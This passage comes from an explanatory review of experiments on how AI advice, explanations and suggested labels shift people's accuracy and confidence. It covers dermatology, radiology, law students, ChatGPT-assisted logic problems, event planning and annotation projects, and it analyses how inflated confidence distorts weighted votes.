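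| | Alone | With AI estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The explanations did not significantly change the size of the errors (p = .6). The last rise in confidence was only 0.06 points. Nicolson and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but their test seems to have treated all 650 estimates in each stage as independent when they came from ten people. The stages also had a fixed order, as in Chanda and colleagues' experiment.

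Trust in the AI did not rise along with confidence. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 out of 5 after participants saw the explanations, but the change was not statistically significant. One participant wrote that the heat maps were often unrelated to the image.

The averages don't show how participants differed. Those who found the explanations helpful gave more confidence ratings of 2 and 4 and fewer of 3, so they became surer of some estimates and less sure of others. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that these participants used the explanations to calibrate their confidence, while the others may have become surer only because they were doing the task for the third time. Participants who found the explanations more helpful also tended to improve more.

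One would expect this if some participants were checking the AI's estimates. But a wider spread of ratings is useful only if the higher ratings go to the better estimates. The main results don't show whether they did, and the pattern comes from a few people in a very small study.

Another participant wrote that they needed no explanation beyond proof that the algorithm was accurate. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, and two coauthors have similarly argued that thorough testing can address concerns about a model's reliability without the problems that explanations introduce. Chanda and colleagues agree that testing is needed but think that clinicians also need to understand a system to have justified trust in it.

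### When non-experts see the explanation

Explanations can help people who know less about a task. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians correct diagnostic advice with or without annotations on the X-ray. The annotations mainly helped physicians who weren't radiologists.

This is the experiment described earlier in which radiologists were slightly more confident when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. That result doesn't show how the annotations affected confidence. The advice was correct, so the experiment also can't show whether annotations make wrong advice more persuasive.

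*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 623 people with no medical background judged whether each of 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the images and wrong on two. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. One group saw nothing more, and the others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much participants' accuracy and confidence changed with the AI's help, in percentage points.

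| | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Accuracy overall | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +1.9 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +0.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +1.9 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. These explanations did best overall in this experiment because the AI was right on most of the images. Compared with no explanation, a written one added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for other AIs, written explanations would be better overall than none only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

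The language model's explanation was also bound to support the AI's diagnosis when that diagnosis was wrong. A separate image model made the diagnosis, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, to explain it. When the image model mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. The mole did look unusual, so this would have seemed plausible to someone without medical training. An explanation produced this way is close to the uninformative kind in the earlier table. Chanda and colleagues' program differed because the features it named had led to its diagnosis.

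Average confidence rose equally with written explanations and with none. But when the AI was wrong, people's confidence matched their accuracy less well with written explanations than with the other formats. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT news article about the study, reports that written explanations made non-experts more confident in their wrong answers. This is nearly the comparison needed to tell the two views apart, and it suggests that non-experts were mostly not checking the AI's reasons.

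Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, even poor written explanations improved people's accuracy more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images did. This suggests that people weren't checking the reasons, since anyone who was should have been less convinced by bad ones. The same concern applies to raters who use AI explanations to check facts, though they are judging a different kind of claim.

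### Physicians who saw the same kinds of explanation

In Xu and colleagues' other experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed 12 skin images each, with the same four kinds of AI output. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each image, which is much harder than choosing between two. Without AI help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, compared with about 79% for the AI.

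The physicians improved most, by about 26 points, when they saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, and least, by about 18 points, with a written explanation. Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction", but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .268).

Physicians' confidence rose significantly only when they saw heat maps (by 2.8 points out of 100) or written explanations (by 3.5 points). Xu and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether explanations raised confidence more than the diagnosis alone did, so these results don't establish that they did. The physicians' accuracy rose by much more than their confidence, so the increase in confidence isn't a sign of overconfidence.

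Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to the AI's errors. In Zewe's article, Xu suggests that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. But the physicians were so rarely right on their own that wrong advice could hardly make them less accurate. A physician who swapped one wrong diagnosis for another would show no drop in accuracy, just like one who had spotted the AI's mistake.

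Better evidence that expertise matters comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

Xu and colleagues also report that written explanations improved the match between the physicians' confidence and accuracy, raising the correlation from 0.08 without AI to 0.49. When the AI was wrong, confidence matched accuracy better with written explanations than with the other formats, the opposite of the result for non-experts. Xu and colleagues think physicians are wary of language models and so consider their explanations more carefully.

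The correlation between accuracy and confidence is the best sign in the study that experts were checking the AI, but it probably compares physicians with one another rather than right diagnoses with wrong ones. Its p-value of .010 implies only about 26 data points, far fewer than the number of diagnoses. If each point is one physician's average, then the more accurate physicians were also more confident. Each physician could still have been equally confident in their right and wrong diagnoses, in which case their confidence had no resolution.

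Neither this study nor those by Chanda and colleagues and Nicolson and colleagues report in their main results how much explanations changed experts' confidence separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues could calculate this from the ratings they collected in the last two phases, although the fixed order of the phases would still be a problem.

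The physicians may also have been more likely to be misled by the AI's errors when they saw its output before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues counted the physicians who gave right answers only on images the AI got right. With written explanations, the share of such physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's output first, the largest increase for any format. The groups averaged only about 19 physicians, so the size of this difference is uncertain. But it fits Xu's view that clinicians can check an explanation by comparing it with a diagnosis they have already made.

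### Step-by-step reasoning

Seeing a model's written reasoning can make specialists more accurate. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons for each, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning for a single diagnosis.

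Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a short answer. The ranked list made no significant difference. It was slightly longer than the step-by-step reasoning, so the amount of text alone doesn't explain the benefit.

| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
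| Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it contained errors. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. This is consistent with the comparison to the ranked list, where radiologists often followed the first suggestion even when it was wrong.

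The comparison with the short answer gives less support to this conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted more of the right diagnoses than those who saw a short answer, but they followed wrong ones about as often, so they were apparently no better at catching mistakes. They also accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%), which is odd if they were checking it carefully. However, these two figures come from different cases, which may explain the difference.

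GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. The extra correct diagnosis could account for more than half of the 7.2-point advantage, since radiologists followed nearly all of GPT-4's correct diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format.

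AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study in which people reading chest images worked with a language model. Higher-quality explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept incorrect ones. Readers' expertise protected them against incorrect suggestions more than their confidence did.

Like the researchers in the breast cancer study mentioned earlier, Spitzer and colleagues didn't ask the radiologists how confident they were. Radiologists who read GPT-4's full chain of reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a short answer, but they may have been surer of those diagnoses when they did.

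## Confidence in work done with chat assistants in law, software and management

The radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning still had to look at a scan and choose a diagnosis. In an office, a chat assistant can write the whole legal memo, computer program or forecast, and a person then reads it and decides whether to use it.

When people work through a problem alone, getting stuck, changing their mind or noticing that two steps contradict each other gives them reason to doubt their work. They get none of these warnings when they read a finished answer. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that instant, fluent answers weaken the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check, especially among novices.

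Fluent text can also seem more reliable than it is. Koch describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people trust a language model's answers more but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Koch suggests that readers may also overestimate their own understanding, because it's hard to tell whether they have understood a fluent explanation or only read it. Search engines seem to have a similar effect. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, cite studies in which looking things up online inflated people's confidence in their own knowledge.

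### How sure to be of an answer the AI wrote

Trust in the AI and confidence in one's own answer nearly merge when the AI wrote the answer. A person who accepts every answer without checking should be exactly as confident in each one as the AI is accurate. Checking can justify more confidence. Let q be the share of the AI's answers that are right, d the share of wrong answers the person catches, and f the share of right answers they reject by mistake:

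P(right | accepted) = q(1 − f) / [q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − d)]

If the AI is right 68% of the time, a person who catches half of its mistakes and rejects one in ten of its right answers should be 79% confident in the answers they accept. To justify 85% confidence, they would have to catch about two thirds of the mistakes.

A lawyer could be well calibrated about each citation in a long memo and still be badly overconfident about the memo as a whole. If the memo cites 20 cases and each citation independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 67%.

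### Logic problems solved with ChatGPT

The experiment with law school admission problems that Koch reports is from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). The 246 participants were US adults recruited online and not chosen for expertise. They answered 20 multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT-4o available, and had to send it at least one message per question. They rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end estimated how many they had got right.

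Participants who used AI got an average of 13.0 questions right, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study. The AI users thought they had got 16.5 right on average. Fernandes and colleagues describe this as a gain of three points and an overestimate of four, though both are about 3.5.

Participants' other answers suggest where the overestimate came from. Before starting, they expected to get 16.0 right with AI, so working through 20 questions hardly changed their estimate. Afterwards, they thought ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 right, when it averaged 13.7. Some participants must have entered impossible numbers above 20, but the average was about 18 even in subgroups that seem to be without such entries. Participants overestimated ChatGPT's score by about as much as their own.

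This makes sense if they mostly adopted its answers. Fifty-nine percent said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, and about three quarters of the nearly 12,000 messages were just copies of the questions. Their confidence in their work was largely trust in the AI, which would have been reasonable for a model that got 18 out of 20 right.

### The same overestimate without AI

Aalto University's press release about the research is titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Testing that claim requires a comparable group without AI, which Fernandes and colleagues included in a second experiment. They promised participants in both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

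| | Without AI (207 people) | With ChatGPT (245 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Estimated score | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| Resolution (0.5 = none) | 0.61 | 0.62 |

People overestimated their scores by about as much with ChatGPT as without AI. With ChatGPT, scores were 3.6 points higher and estimates were 3.5 points higher, so the extra confidence was justified on average. In both groups, confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

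However, the people with ChatGPT may have had a worse idea of how much they needed to check. They thought they had made about 3 mistakes but had made nearly 7, while the people without AI thought they had made about 6 but had made about 10. Those with ChatGPT were also about 10 points more confident in their wrong answers. Similarly, the physicians who used RaDaR to diagnose rare diseases made fewer mistakes but had less doubt about the ones they made.

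The two groups may not be perfectly comparable. Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 people who worked without AI, mostly for finishing too quickly, but only 5 of the 250 who used ChatGPT. The people who remained in the group without AI may therefore have been more careful on average. If careful people assess their own performance more accurately, the comparison would make ChatGPT's effect on self-assessment look worse than it was.

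Fernandes and colleagues also report that AI removed the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of the weakest performers to overestimate themselves most. In both experiments, the lowest-scoring participants with ChatGPT still overestimated their scores by more than the highest-scoring ones. The researchers base their claim on a statistical model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from a poor sense of one's own skill. In that model, people working without AI were the main group with a poor sense of their own skill. ChatGPT also pulled most people's scores towards its own, which left less difference in skill to detect.

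### Knowing about AI

In both experiments, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. The correlations were 0.21 and 0.20, so differences in this rating accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. These people didn't score any higher, and in the second experiment their confidence was also a slightly worse guide to which of their answers were right.

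Participants rated their own knowledge of AI, though, and someone who overrates that knowledge may overrate their test score for the same reason. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' self-rated AI skills predicted neither how well they regulated their use of a language model on a science task nor how well they did on it. The result from Fernandes and colleagues therefore doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse at judging their work.

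### Better legal writing with mixed accuracy

Two randomised trials with law students show that a draft's quality and accuracy can diverge. In one trial, upper-level students completed legal assignments with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that bases its answers on sources it retrieves. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, both tools improved the overall quality of the students' work in four of the six assignments.

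Graders found work done with Vincent AI clearer, better organised and more professional. But the work's accuracy hardly improved in any assignment, and fell in one. Students using Vincent AI submitted 3 invented facts, compared with 4 for those without AI and 11 for those using o1-preview. The first two numbers are too close to distinguish, but o1-preview seems to have added errors while making the work better overall.

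Clear organisation is usually a sign that a writer has thought carefully about a problem. A draft organised by the software reassures its reader just as much, though less thought went into it. That could mislead a supervising partner as easily as the student. The published results measure the quality of the work rather than anyone's confidence in it, so they show how overconfidence could arise but not that it did.

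The other trial's results were more encouraging. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes how about 100 upper-level students synthesised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved their overall performance by nearly 60%. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, attributes this to a better understanding of the legal framework. If he is right, people can learn from a draft they didn't write, and at least some of the confidence they gain from it is justified.

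### Executives, office workers and programmers

Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025) describes an experiment in which executives forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them to consult ChatGPT or talk to colleagues in small groups before revising their forecasts. The two groups had started with similar expectations, but those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic. Dataconomy also lists inaccuracy and overconfidence among the key findings.

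Nobody reconsidered their forecast alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of colleagues who urged caution. Heath and Gonzalez found that discussion can raise confidence by itself, so it isn't a neutral comparison either. The accuracy result also depends heavily on one company's share price. If the price had risen sharply, the more optimistic group would have looked more accurate.

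Language models have biases that could produce this result. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that models forecast that recent trends would continue, although individual shares' returns tend to reverse. The forecasts were too optimistic, and the ranges the models gave for likely returns were too narrow. An executive who took both the forecast and the range from a chat assistant would be overconfident too.

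For everyday office work, the main evidence is the survey of 319 knowledge workers mentioned earlier, which Lee and colleagues published in 2025. It covered 936 occasions when the workers had used generative AI, and those with more self-confidence reported more critical thinking. Koch concludes that confidence is a problem mainly when it comes from fluent output instead of feedback on one's competence. The survey results fit this view but can't establish it, because workers reported their own effort and the survey didn't measure whether their work was right.

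Programmers can check code by running it, while lawyers and executives usually have no comparable test for their work. But a successful run justifies confidence only in what it tested, since a program that works in a demonstration may still fail on unusual input or let an attacker in.

Programmers can also confuse speed with correctness. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of coding studies. It found that generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned. A programmer may be right that AI saves time but wrong to believe that the code is secure or that they could fix it without help. Researchers who ask only whether AI "helps" would not be able to separate these beliefs.

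### Event plans with missing steps

Colombatto and colleagues tested AI-generated advice on event planning, a task with no single right answer. In their randomised experiment, 300 online participants in the United States planned four events, such as a staff retreat and a dinner party. For the second and third events, 146 participants saw a plan by GPT-4 and could use as much of it as they liked, while the other 154 worked alone. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each GPT-4 plan.

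A language model scored participants' plans by how many steps they shared with a reference answer. Participants who saw GPT-4's plan included 55.5% of those steps, compared with 43.5% for those who worked alone. But they included only 17.9% of the steps that the researchers had removed from GPT-4's plan, compared with 24.7% for those who worked alone. Seeing the plan seems to have made people less likely to think of the steps it lacked.

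Participants who were more confident in their ability to plan an event wrote more complete plans, and GPT-4's advice did not significantly change this link (p = .154). Participants rated their confidence before they saw the GPT-4 plan, so the ratings measure how well they expected to do, not whether reading a fluent plan made them too sure of the finished version.

Participants also rated their confidence after each event. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the advice boosted self-confidence, but the estimated effect was almost zero for someone who started with average confidence. Compared with working alone, advice somewhat raised the confidence of people who started out unsure and somewhat lowered that of people who started out sure. The advice had no detectable effect on participants' confidence before the last event, which everyone planned without AI. In the income-prediction experiment,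 the effect on confidence did carry over to work done without AI, but there the AI stated its confidence level.

An earlier experiment by the same team gave a different result. Its 200 participants could choose whether to see GPT-4's plan, and the link between confidence and completeness differed between those who asked to see it and those who didn't (p = .046). Among those who asked, more confident people wrote less complete plans, probably because they copied less of GPT-4's plan, which was more detailed than their own. People who choose to use AI also differ from those who don't, so the randomised experiment is the better test of the AI's effect.

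### Fraction problems practised with AI

Maier and colleagues studied how practising with AI affects people's view of their own skill. Their 704 participants, recruited online in the United Kingdom, practised ten fraction arithmetic problems. One group had no AI, and four groups had an assistant that gave hints by default and the complete answer only on request. Everyone saw the correct solution after each problem. Participants then predicted their score on a six-question test without AI, took the test and rated their confidence in each answer.

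The five groups did not differ significantly in the errors in their predictions (p = .219) or the resolution of their confidence (p = .662). Participants were judging their own unaided answers, so the experiment tests whether practice with AI distorts people's later view of their skill. It does not test whether they can judge work that an AI has written.

People also relied little on the AI, which limited any distortion it could cause. In the group with the basic assistant, only 39% ever asked for a complete answer. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Those who practised maths with a version of GPT-4 that had no safeguards for learning did 17% worse than the control group when they later worked without AI. According to Maier and colleagues, the students did not recognise this decline.

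The result for predictions is less clear than the p-value suggests. All five groups underestimated their scores, by an average of 0.93 questions without AI and between 0.53 and 0.68 with it. A single test across five groups can miss a consistent difference between one group and the other four. Combined, the four AI groups underestimated their scores by 0.34 questions less than the group without AI, with a p-value of about .03. Maier and colleagues did not plan this comparison, so it is only a hint that practising with AI raised people's view of their skill relative to their results, which here would have made their predictions more accurate.

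The resolution result is imprecise. Nearly half the participants got every test question right or every one wrong, so researchers couldn't calculate how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Average resolution was 0.70 after practice with the basic assistant and 0.75 without AI. The margin of error allows for anything from a fall of about 0.14 to a small rise.

The experiment's main aim was to reduce people's dependence on the assistant. After each problem, two of the groups received a short note describing how they had used the AI and what this meant for their practice. The share of problems on which these groups asked for a complete answer was about 5 percentage points lower than in the AI groups without notes, and they scored about 5 points higher on the test. Their self-assessment did not measurably improve, so people can start using AI more sensibly without getting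 better at judging their own answers.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each experiment asked people to judge.

| Experiment | What the AI did | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Answered logic problems | Their finished, assisted answers |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Wrote event plans | Their planning ability, before seeing the AI's plan |
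| Maier and colleagues | Helped with practice | Their later answers without AI |

Only Fernandes and colleagues measured confidence in the assisted work itself. Their participants greatly overestimated how well they had done with AI, but in the second experiment people working without AI overestimated by just as much. The study's result on whether AI makes self-assessment worse is therefore closer to those of the other two studies than the paper's title suggests.

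These experiments still differ from the one with medical students in Germany, whose confidence stopped tracking their accuracy when they used ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, the students tended to be less sure when they were wrong, and on the arthritis case many of them abandoned a correct diagnosis after using it. The people solving logic problems were barely more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones even without AI, so AI could do little to make their confidence less accurate. The people doing fractions had a better sense of which answers were right, but took their test without AI. Professionals often know more about their work than online volunteers know about logic puzzles, so they may be better at judging when they are right, and an assistant's draft may weaken that ability more.

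## Confidence reported on labels that an AI suggested

Labelling projects often show people a model's suggested label and ask them to confirm or correct it, which researchers call pre-annotation. The finished labels then train another model or serve as the answer key for testing one. A program may also use the labellers' stated confidence directly, so misplaced confidence can affect more than their own decisions.

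### What projects do with label confidence

Several people often label the same item, and the project then has to settle on one answer. A majority vote counts everyone equally, while a confidence-weighted vote gives more influence to people who are surer. For questions with two possible answers, *Group Decisions based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (2020) describes the standard rule, which goes back to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). If c is a rater's confidence, their vote counts in proportion to their log-odds:

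weight = ln(c / (1 − c))

A student who is 76% confident gets a weight of 1.15 and outvotes two classmates who are each 51% confident and get weights of 0.04. This weighting rule assumes that the raters make independent errors. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) points out that the rule is optimal only if the weights reflect how often each rater is right.

Confidence can also go into the training data. An ordinary label for a photograph might be "cat", while a soft label might be 80% cat and 20% dog, which teaches the model that the picture is ambiguous. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) collected 6,200 soft labels for 1,000 images by asking each person for probabilities. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) builds soft labels from each person's answer, confidence and optional second choice, after correcting the confidence for miscalibration. *Enhancing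 the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) uses experts' soft labels to teach models which medical cases are ambiguous.

People who compare two AI answers can similarly say how strongly they prefer one. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested whether this helps to train a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. Using stated strength of preference improved the reward model's benchmark score by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Using the level of agreement among four raters improved it by 3.0 points, but agreement would be misleading if all four had seen the same AI suggestion.

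Low confidence can also identify items to recheck. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) reports that reviewers checked the 40 items on which a language model was least confident and confirmed its answer on 35. They also confirmed all 24 answers in a random sample of the remaining items, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 12% among them.

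### One inflated rating can decide a vote

Suppose two unaided raters are each right 75% of the time and a third, who sees an AI's suggestions, is right 80% of the time. There are two possible answers, and the three raters make independent errors. If all of them report calibrated confidence, each unaided rater has a log-odds weight of 1.10 and the assisted rater has 1.39. When the unaided raters agree with each other and the assisted rater disagrees, their answer wins with a combined weight of 2.20, as it should, because it is right in 69% of such cases.

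If the assisted rater reports 95% confidence instead, their weight rises to 2.94 and they win.

| Assisted rater's stated confidence | Their weight | Weight of the other two together | Accuracy of the final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.20 | 86% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.20 | 80% |

If the assisted rater's stated confidence is above 90%, that rater decides every label, and the project gains nothing from paying the other two. A simple majority vote, which ignores confidence, would have kept the accuracy at 86%.

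A project can correct for overstated confidence if it knows the right answers to some items. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) describes a method that uses past results to weight each rater's confidence, so a rater who habitually overstates it counts for less.

### Three raters who follow one AI

Now suppose three assisted raters all choose the same label, each with 90% confidence. *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification* (2021) gives the formula for the combined confidence, where S is the sum of the weights:

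combined confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

Each rater has a weight of 2.20, so S is 6.59 and the combined confidence is 99.9%. But if all three simply follow one AI that is right 85% of the time, the label is also right 85% of the time. Among 10,000 of these labels, there would be 1,500 mistakes instead of the roughly 14 implied by the combined confidence. Averaging the three ratings into a soft label would overstate the confidence less, because the average is 90%, only five points too high.

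Agreement means less when raters make the same errors, as the expert and the AI reading X-rays did, but assisted raters don't always copy the AI this closely. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had 336 medical trainees in China judge whether each of 30 lung scans showed cancer and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. The AI was right on 25 of the scans (83%). The researchers calculated how often a majority of three trainees would have been right, and how often it would have been right if their errors had been independent.

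| | No AI | AI while judging scans |
|---|---|---|
| One trainee's accuracy | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 70.5% | 82.6% |
| The same, if errors were independent | 75.6% | 84.9% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 13.6 points | 7.6 points |

Shared errors hurt the trainees with AI less than half as much as those without it. The trainees with AI chose its answer on 77% of the scans it got right but only 33% of those it got wrong, so they weren't just copying it. A majority vote among three of them was still no more accurate than the AI alone. Trainees who had also seen the AI's output during their training did better, and their majority vote was right 88.8% of the time.

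The trainees' confidence also matched their accuracy better with AI. The size of the gap between the two depends on how the confidence ratings are converted to percentages. He and colleagues counted a 1 as 50% and a 10 as 100%. On that conversion, the trainees with AI were close to calibrated, because chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 6 points over 30 scans.

### Crowdworkers who took the AI's suggestions

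Crowdworkers followed the AI much more closely in the experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). In it, 410 people produced over 7,000 annotations. Most participants labelled quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, using 20 labels such as "Family & Friends" for people who had influenced a health decision. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes.

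One group saw no suggestions. The others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that identified them as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the form. Schroeder and colleagues also tested suggestions from Llama, another language model, and repeated part of the experiment with conversations from Boston.

The suggestions didn't save time. People took an average of 54 seconds per New York quote without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were. At the end, everyone rated their confidence in their answers and their understanding of the task from 1 to 5. Every group that saw suggestions for the New York quotes gave significantly higher ratings on both. For the Boston quotes, the paper is inconsistent about whether confidence rose.

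Each person also answered two questions that checked their understanding. People who saw suggestions felt they understood the task better, but the failure rate on these questions was 11.6% overall and didn't differ significantly between groups. The questions were easy, chosen because nearly everyone in an earlier test had agreed on the answer, so people could have improved on harder quotes without the checks showing it.

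People's labels moved strongly towards GPT-4's. The table shows the results for the New York quotes.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels chosen by at least 3 of 5 people | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels chosen by all 5 people | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score measures how well a model's labels match an answer key. It falls when the model adds labels that aren't in the key or misses ones that are, and a perfect match scores 1. Schroeder and colleagues used the majority's labels as the key. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because people had seen its suggestions (as plain text, for this comparison) before labelling. For one label, about health education by community organisations, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

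A developer who tested GPT-4 on the assisted labels would therefore think it much better at this task than one who tested it on unaided labels. We can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth. The task was subjective, and unaided crowdworkers often disagreed with one another, so Schroeder and colleagues didn't measure accuracy in the strict sense. GPT-4 may have applied some definitions better than the crowd did, in which case the extra confidence was partly justified. The community workers who wrote the definitions could judge how well GPT-4 applied them better than another set of crowdworkers could.

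People rated their confidence only once, so the ratings also can't show whether people were more confident in their better labels. A project therefore couldn't use the ratings to weight votes on individual quotes or to choose which quotes to check.

People with more training follow suggestions too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. For *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), Islam and Goldwasser asked nine people, mostly academic researchers, to check GPT-4o's labels for the moral arguments in tweets about vaccines. The participants accepted 64.8% of the labels without GPT-4o's explanations and 90.8% with them. Islam and Goldwasser report these figures as accuracy, but persuasive explanations could produce the same rise. All nine participants said the labels and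 explanations made the task easier, which might well make people more confident, but they didn't rate their confidence.

### Teaching videos with planted errors

Researchers can measure how often people accept bad suggestions by planting some. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this with an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve raters, all with a degree and some teaching experience, scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement with the AI from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores by at least two points.

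Raters disagreed (an agreement rating of 1 or 2) with the 26 planted errors in the analysis 44% of the time and with good AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

Raters let 56% of the planted errors pass but rarely adopted them. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was planted, and only 17% of those revisions (about 11 of 312 scores) moved towards the planted score and away from the right one. Letting an error pass could mean that the rater gave a neutral rating of 3, or had already given a similar score before seeing the AI's.

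The agreement ratings measure raters' trust in a particular AI score, not their confidence in their own scores. A project could still use these ratings to decide which AI scores to check, but they would be a weak filter. If 10% of AI scores were as bad as the planted ones, accepting every score that a single rater didn't dispute would reduce the share of bad scores only to about 6.5%.

When the AI's scores were left unaltered, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw its output. However, the researcher who set the reference scores had consulted the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues instead used references based on the raters' first scores, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. The study also did not include a second rating without AI.

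The raters agreed with one another more after seeing the AI's output. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the output helped, but people who all see the same suggestion tend to agree more even if the suggestion is wrong, as the crowdworkers' labels for the New York quotes suggest.

### Confidence on single findings in medicine and law

A few medical studies record confidence for each finding or case, which is closer to what a labelling project needs. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, the two readers rated their confidence in each aneurysm they marked, including false alarms, and their confidence didn't change significantly with AI.

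In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, the false findings made inexperienced readers doubt correct answers. They called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

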